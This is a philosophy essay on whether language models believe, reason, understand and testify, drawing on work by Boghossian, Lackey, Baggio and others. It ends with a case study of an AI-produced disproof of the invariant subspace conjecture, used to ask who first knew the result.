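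She does believe that their size makes little difference here, so the example doesn't show that she could understand the bursting can without any beliefs about gases. A better case for Dellsén is a geologist who withholds belief from plate tectonics because so many successful theories later proved false. She still uses the theory to explain earthquakes and work out where they are likely, and does both as well as a colleague who believes it. It would be odd to say that only the colleague understands earthquakes.

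A norm of belief doesn't apply to acceptance, so even if models cannot have beliefs because that norm doesn't apply to their states, they might still be able to accept a theory and so understand something. But Hernandez Flowerman's conditional covers intentions as well as beliefs. If accepting a theory means adopting a policy of relying on it, acceptance looks a lot like intending, and a model without intentions couldn't accept anything either. One could avoid this problem by requiring only a stable disposition to use the theory in drawing conclusions, which researchers can test for.

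Baggio rejects the suggestion that AI systems might understand things by accepting them. He points out that a logician can understand a rival theory of which arguments are valid while thinking it wrong, but she doesn't then understand validity by means of that theory. To do so, he argues, she would have to make the theory part of her own outlook and be able to reflect on it and endorse it from a first-person perspective, which AI systems lack. The distinction between understanding a theory and understanding what it is about is good. But the logician neither believes the rival theory nor relies on it when she assesses arguments, so her case can't show which of these lacks keeps her from understanding validity through it. The requirement of a first-person perspective needs a separate argument.

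### Reasoning

In 2014 Paul Boghossian proposed that a thinker who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it, and must draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition, and it is meant to separate reasoning from trains of thought. In one of his examples, a depressive at a party thinks "I am having so much fun", and this makes him think of all the suffering in the world, but he doesn't infer the second thought from the first.

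Cappelen and Dever gave Claude a problem that seems to call for inference. Four people run a race, and exactly two of them tie. How many results are possible? There are 6 ways to choose the pair that ties, and 3! = 6 ways to order the pair and the two remaining runners, so the answer is

6 × 6 = 36.

Claude answered correctly and could write out the steps. Cappelen and Dever take this as good evidence that it reasoned, though they admit that the written steps might have played no part in producing the answer. Even if the steps did play a part, Boghossian's condition requires Claude to have taken them to support the answer.

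If reasoning requires taking the premises to support the conclusion, and taking them to do so means believing that they do, then nothing without beliefs can reason. But that reading leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. The belief that the premises support the conclusion is one more premise, so the thinker needs a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on. Boghossian stops the regress by treating rule-following as unanalysable, but this gives researchers little to look for in a model.

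Susanna Siegel defends a less demanding account, on which people can infer a conclusion without judging that their evidence supports it. Someone queueing at a post office might hear the clerk talk to a customer and conclude that the clerk is kind. They have responded to what they heard, though they may not be able to say which remarks led them to that conclusion. Researchers could test whether a model responds to its earlier steps in a similar way. They could change 3! to 4! in Claude's working and let it continue. If Claude is relying on that step, it should now answer 6 × 24 = 144.

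Siegel drops the taking condition, but on her account the conclusion of an inference is still ordinarily a belief. Suppositions are a better example of reasoning without belief. A mathematician proving that there is no largest prime number begins by supposing that there is one, without believing it, and derives a contradiction. As Baggio notes, such reasoning can give someone warrant for a conclusion even if they reject the premise. So a system with no beliefs might be able to carry out every step of a proof, and a reader might be the first to believe the theorem.

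### Teachers who don't believe what they teach

Whether that reader can know the theorem depends on what a source has to have in order to pass something on. Many epistemologists think of testimony as a way of handing over knowledge, so that a speaker can't give a hearer knowledge the speaker doesn't have. Counter-closure principles put this idea precisely, and Baggio discusses three of them:

- Inference: if you know a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise, you know the premise.
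- Testimony: if you know something solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, the speaker knows it.
- Understanding: if you understand a phenomenon solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, the speaker understands it.

If models neither know nor understand anything, the principles for testimony and understanding imply that users can't gain knowledge or understanding from a model's word alone. The principles still allow a tourist to know that the parliament is in Canberra after hearing it from a model and confirming it on a map, because that knowledge doesn't rest only on the model's word.

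The principle for inference faces a counterexample from Ted Warfield. A man looks at his watch, reads 2:58 and infers that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. The time is really 2:57, so his premise is false and he can't know it, but he does know that he isn't late. In an older case, from Keith Lehrer, a student sees a classmate called Nogot driving a Ford and infers that someone in the class owns one. Nogot doesn't own it, but another classmate happens to own a Ford, so the student's belief is true but isn't knowledge. Baggio explains the difference by pointing out that the man could fall back on "It's about 2:58" if he discovered his mistake, while the student would have nothing similar.

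Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample to the principle for testimony involves a schoolteacher called Stella, who is a creationist because of her religious faith. Stella admits that the scientific evidence is against her, and thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. So she prepares careful notes from reliable books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her and seem to come to know this, even though Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

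In another of Lackey's cases, a woman consistently misperceives animals and consistently lies about them. Whenever she sees a deer, for example, she thinks it is a horse and says it is a deer. Her beliefs about the animals are false and her reports are insincere, but the reports are reliable. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from what speakers say, and that this depends on whether the statements are reliable, not on whether the speakers believe them.

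Federica Malfatti extended the argument to understanding. In her example, Lilith is a science teacher who privately denies that people are causing climate change but accurately explains the scientific consensus, including how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Her pupils may come to understand global warming. On some accounts of understanding, Lilith understands it too, so the case is not a counterexample. Even if she doesn't, she doesn't simply pass understanding on to her pupils, because they have to work out for themselves how the parts of the explanation fit together. The principle for understanding is therefore less plausible from the start than the one for testimony.

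Baggio replaces the teacher with an imaginary AI system, HealthBot-X, which has no beliefs. In his example, Tom has had unexplained pain, weakness and episodes of paralysis for five years. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history, and the system suggests that he may have stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors accept the suggestion, the diagnosis is confirmed and he improves with treatment. Baggio argues that this case has the same structure as those of Stella and Lilith. In each, a source without the relevant belief conveys reliable information, and the hearers gain knowledge or understanding from it.

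Stella doesn't believe in evolution, but she believes that the evidence supports it and chooses her words accordingly. HealthBot-X has no beliefs even about the evidence, and this difference could matter. Baggio can reply that Stella's beliefs matter only because they make her lessons reliable, and that training could make a system's output reliable in another way. Lackey's example of a woman who lies about animals supports this reply, since nothing the woman believes about them is correct.

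A more serious problem is that Tom's doctors don't rely solely on the system. They also review its considerations and use a test. Baggio answers that the system's output alone gave them a basic understanding, which the test then deepened. But they learned from the output only that Tom might have the syndrome, and before the test they probably knew only that this was worth investigating. The counterexample would be clearer if they had treated him at once.

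One might also object that Stella only relays what biologists know. Baggio, following Lackey, replies that the author of Stella's textbook could be a creationist too. This still leaves room for a weaker principle, that somebody at the start of the chain must know, even if the people in between don't. Stella's lesson satisfies it, because biologists know about *Homo erectus*. Refuting the principle requires a source that starts a chain without knowing. Baggio's best candidate is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicted the structures of many proteins before anybody had worked them out.

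### Who answers for what a model says

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can testify. Following Robert Brandom, they hold that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't really asserted it. They add that machines are never responsible for what they do, which nearly everyone who writes on the ethics of AI accepts. They conclude that machines can't assert anything and that their outputs, by themselves, give nobody a reason to believe anything.

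They compare AI outputs to the squawks of a parrot trained to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. If you know the parrot is reliable, you can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, as you might from a light sensor. But you are relying on a correlation, and the parrot hasn't told you anything. In the same way, people can rely on a machine once somebody vouches for it. That person doesn't need to understand how the machine works, and may only have watched it get things right for a long time. If it then gets something wrong, the person who vouched for it has to answer for the mistake, and can cite the machine's output as an excuse but not as a justification.

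The argument assumes that only someone who is morally responsible can be answerable for a claim. Young children are a problem for this assumption. A four-year-old who says that the postman has come can let her father know it, and can point to the letters if he doubts her, though nobody would hold her morally responsible for a mistake. It seems at least as natural to say that she told him as to say that he is vouching for her.

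Baggio defends AI testimony with a less demanding norm. We can judge whether a heart pumps blood reliably without supposing that the heart is responsible for anything, and we can judge the accuracy of HealthBot-X's medical information the same way. But we can also judge a thermometer this way, so Baggio still has to explain why an AI system testifies and a thermometer doesn't.

Whether a model counts as a speaker or an instrument matters less to users than to theorists, since people can learn from instruments such as thermometers. But it does affect what users need before they can trust a model. Many philosophers think you may take a stranger's word for the way to the station unless you have reason to doubt it. Few would say the same of a reading from an unfamiliar instrument, which you can trust only if you have reason to think it works. If models are instruments, users need evidence that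 they are reliable, or need to trust somebody who has it. They also can't question a model as they could a person, or blame it if things go wrong. Philosophers who think we always need evidence of a stranger's reliability will see less of a loss for users if models are instruments.

At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco compared four models of how people come to know things from generative AI, in which the system is an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent. He suggested that different models might suit different technologies.

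### Learning from outputs that mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than Sparrow and Flenady by arguing, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, that what a model writes has no meaning. They go less far about knowledge, because they argue that people can still gain it from what a model writes.

If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intentions determine whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all language depends on intentions in this way, because marks and sounds mean nothing on their own, and a speaker has to intend to use them according to the conventions of some community. They think language models have no such intentions, so if a model writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, there is no fact about what "bat" means.

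A user who asked about flying mammals would take a model's sentence "Bats can fly" to be about the animal, and would learn something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that she gives the words an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. She picks the interpretation from which she expects to learn the most, and she would expect to learn nothing from a claim that cricket bats can fly. They add that this isn't learning from testimony, since the model hasn't asserted anything. They leave open what kind of knowledge it is, and whether people who mistake the outputs for assertions are still justified in relying on them.

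Pretence alone can't explain how users gain knowledge from a model. If an ant crawling over sand happened to trace the words "A bat is stuck in the window", you could pretend that somebody had written them, but you wouldn't learn anything about the window, even if there was a bat in it. A model's output differs from the ant's trail because, on many subjects, its sentences are mostly true when read as ordinary English. As with the parrot, people can learn from the output because it is reliable under the usual interpretation. The user also needs some background knowledge to pick the right interpretation. Everyone knows that cricket bats don't fly, but someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may be unable to tell which reading of an ambiguous answer is true.

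Another speaker at the UC Irvine conference, Edward Mark, treats a model as a reporter of what an expert would say. On his account, a user is justified in believing an answer if a relevant expert has asserted it, the model reliably reports that assertion, and the user has good reason to think it does. This account fits answers to questions about bats or capital cities, but not answers that no expert has given.

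### Who first knew that the conjecture was false

In late 2026 a model gave an answer of that kind to a famous problem in mathematics. A linear operator moves the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. If you stretch a sheet of rubber sideways, for example, the horizontal line through its centre stays on itself. With complex numbers, every linear operator on a space of finitely many dimensions (two or more) has an invariant line. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, for spaces such as ℓ², whose points are infinite lists of complex numbers with squared sizes that add up to a finite total. The conjecture was that every bounded operator on such a space has a closed invariant subspace besides the trivial ones. To disprove it, one needs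 a single operator T such that, for every closed subspace M,

if T(M) ⊆ M, then M = {0} or M = ℓ².

The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), gives the order of events. On 5 November, while working on the invariant subspace problem, Anthropic's model Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had obtained in October on a more modest question. On 14 November an internal research version of Claude found the disproof. It builds an operator as a limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then derives a contradiction from the assumption that this operator has a non-trivial invariant subspace. Anthropic researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. On 2 December the company published the five-page paper with a version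 in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Two further checking programs, which Antipov (2026) names as con-leche and con-ron in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, accepted the main theorems.

If models have beliefs and can reason, as Cappelen and Dever argue, it is natural to conclude that the model knew on 14 November that the conjecture was false. It had a proof, which is about as good a justification as anyone can have, and it didn't get the theorem from anybody else. If instead models have no beliefs and knowledge requires belief, the model has never known this, and the researchers were the first to know, once they had confirmed the argument some time between 14 November and 2 December.

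The researchers didn't rely on the model's word, so their knowledge is no counterexample to the principle for testimony. A reader who follows a proof can see for herself that the theorem is true, whatever the writer knows or believes. The same point applies to another of Baggio's examples, a rebellious genius who presents a correct proof to experts while refusing to commit to any of it. The experts learn the theorem from someone who doesn't know it, but if they check every step, they don't learn it solely from his testimony.

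An employee might instead have read only the model's announcement on 14 November and believed it at once. According to the counter-closure principle, she wouldn't have known that the conjecture was false unless the model did. The same follows from the weaker principle, because the model was at the start of the chain. On Baggio's account, she could have known it before any other person did, provided the model's method for producing such results was reliable. On Mark's account, she would have had no justification, because no expert had asserted the result.

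Baggio's condition is demanding here. Nikolaj Pedersen, also speaking at UC Irvine, argued that many true beliefs people get from AI are not knowledge because they are not safe, meaning roughly that they could easily have been false. If the model had announced several flawed solutions to famous problems that month, each as confidently as this one, the employee was lucky. Human experts have not always been safe sources on this problem either. In January 2013 the mathematicians Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the conjecture was true. Within days, somebody found a gap in it that Cowen and Gallardo couldn't close.

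Cowen and Gallardo withdrew their paper and promised to make no more announcements until other specialists had reviewed the work. Sparrow and Flenady think a machine can't be accountable in this way. The only named author of the December paper is Claude, so on their view no named author can stand behind it. Readers' assurance comes instead from a note at the end, which states that researchers confirmed the argument, and from the company that published the paper. The researchers could know the result as soon as they had checked it, and other people could begin to rely on it on 2 December.

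On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the text of 14 November meant nothing until a reader interpreted it. The Lean proof raised a practical version of this problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no machine checks that the theorem in Lean is the one in the paper, and Anthropic lists some differences. For instance, T is a limit in a weaker sense in Lean than in the paper. People therefore have to read the formal statement and decide what it means. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) did this on 6 December by expanding every definition in the statement, and found that the statement does concern Hilbert spaces, the family that includes ℓ². The proof also passed three checking programs. As a control, the audit removed the requirement that the subspace be closed. The theorem is false without that requirement,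 and the proof failed.

| View | Who first knew that the conjecture was false | When |
|---|---|---|
| Models have beliefs and can reason (Cappelen and Dever) | The model | 14 November |
| Models have no beliefs, and testimony only passes on knowledge | The researchers, by following the proof | When they confirmed it, by 2 December |
| A reliable source need not know anything (Baggio) | The first person to believe the output, if the model was reliable enough | Possibly 14 November |
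| Only accountable speakers can testify (Sparrow and Flenady) | The researchers, who could then vouch for it to others | When they confirmed it, by 2 December |
| The output is meaningless (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | The first reader to interpret the text and have good reason to rely on it, probably a researcher | By 2 December |

Understanding may have come at a different time from knowledge. Someone who trusts the Lean check can know that T has no non-trivial invariant subspace without understanding why. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»*, reviews an article by Jordana Cepelewicz about this problem. Mathematicians value understanding above all, and AI can give them correct answers too opaque to provide it, so they face the hard work of turning machine proofs into something people can use. According to Go Check Yourself, the mathematician Cătălin Badea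 has already published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction.

If understanding requires a first-person perspective that models lack, then some human reader was the first to understand why the conjecture fails. On Dellsén's account, the model could have been the first. Researchers could test this by describing changes to the construction that the paper doesn't discuss, such as removing the small perturbations that connect the blocks of T, and asking the model which changes would give T a non-trivial invariant subspace.
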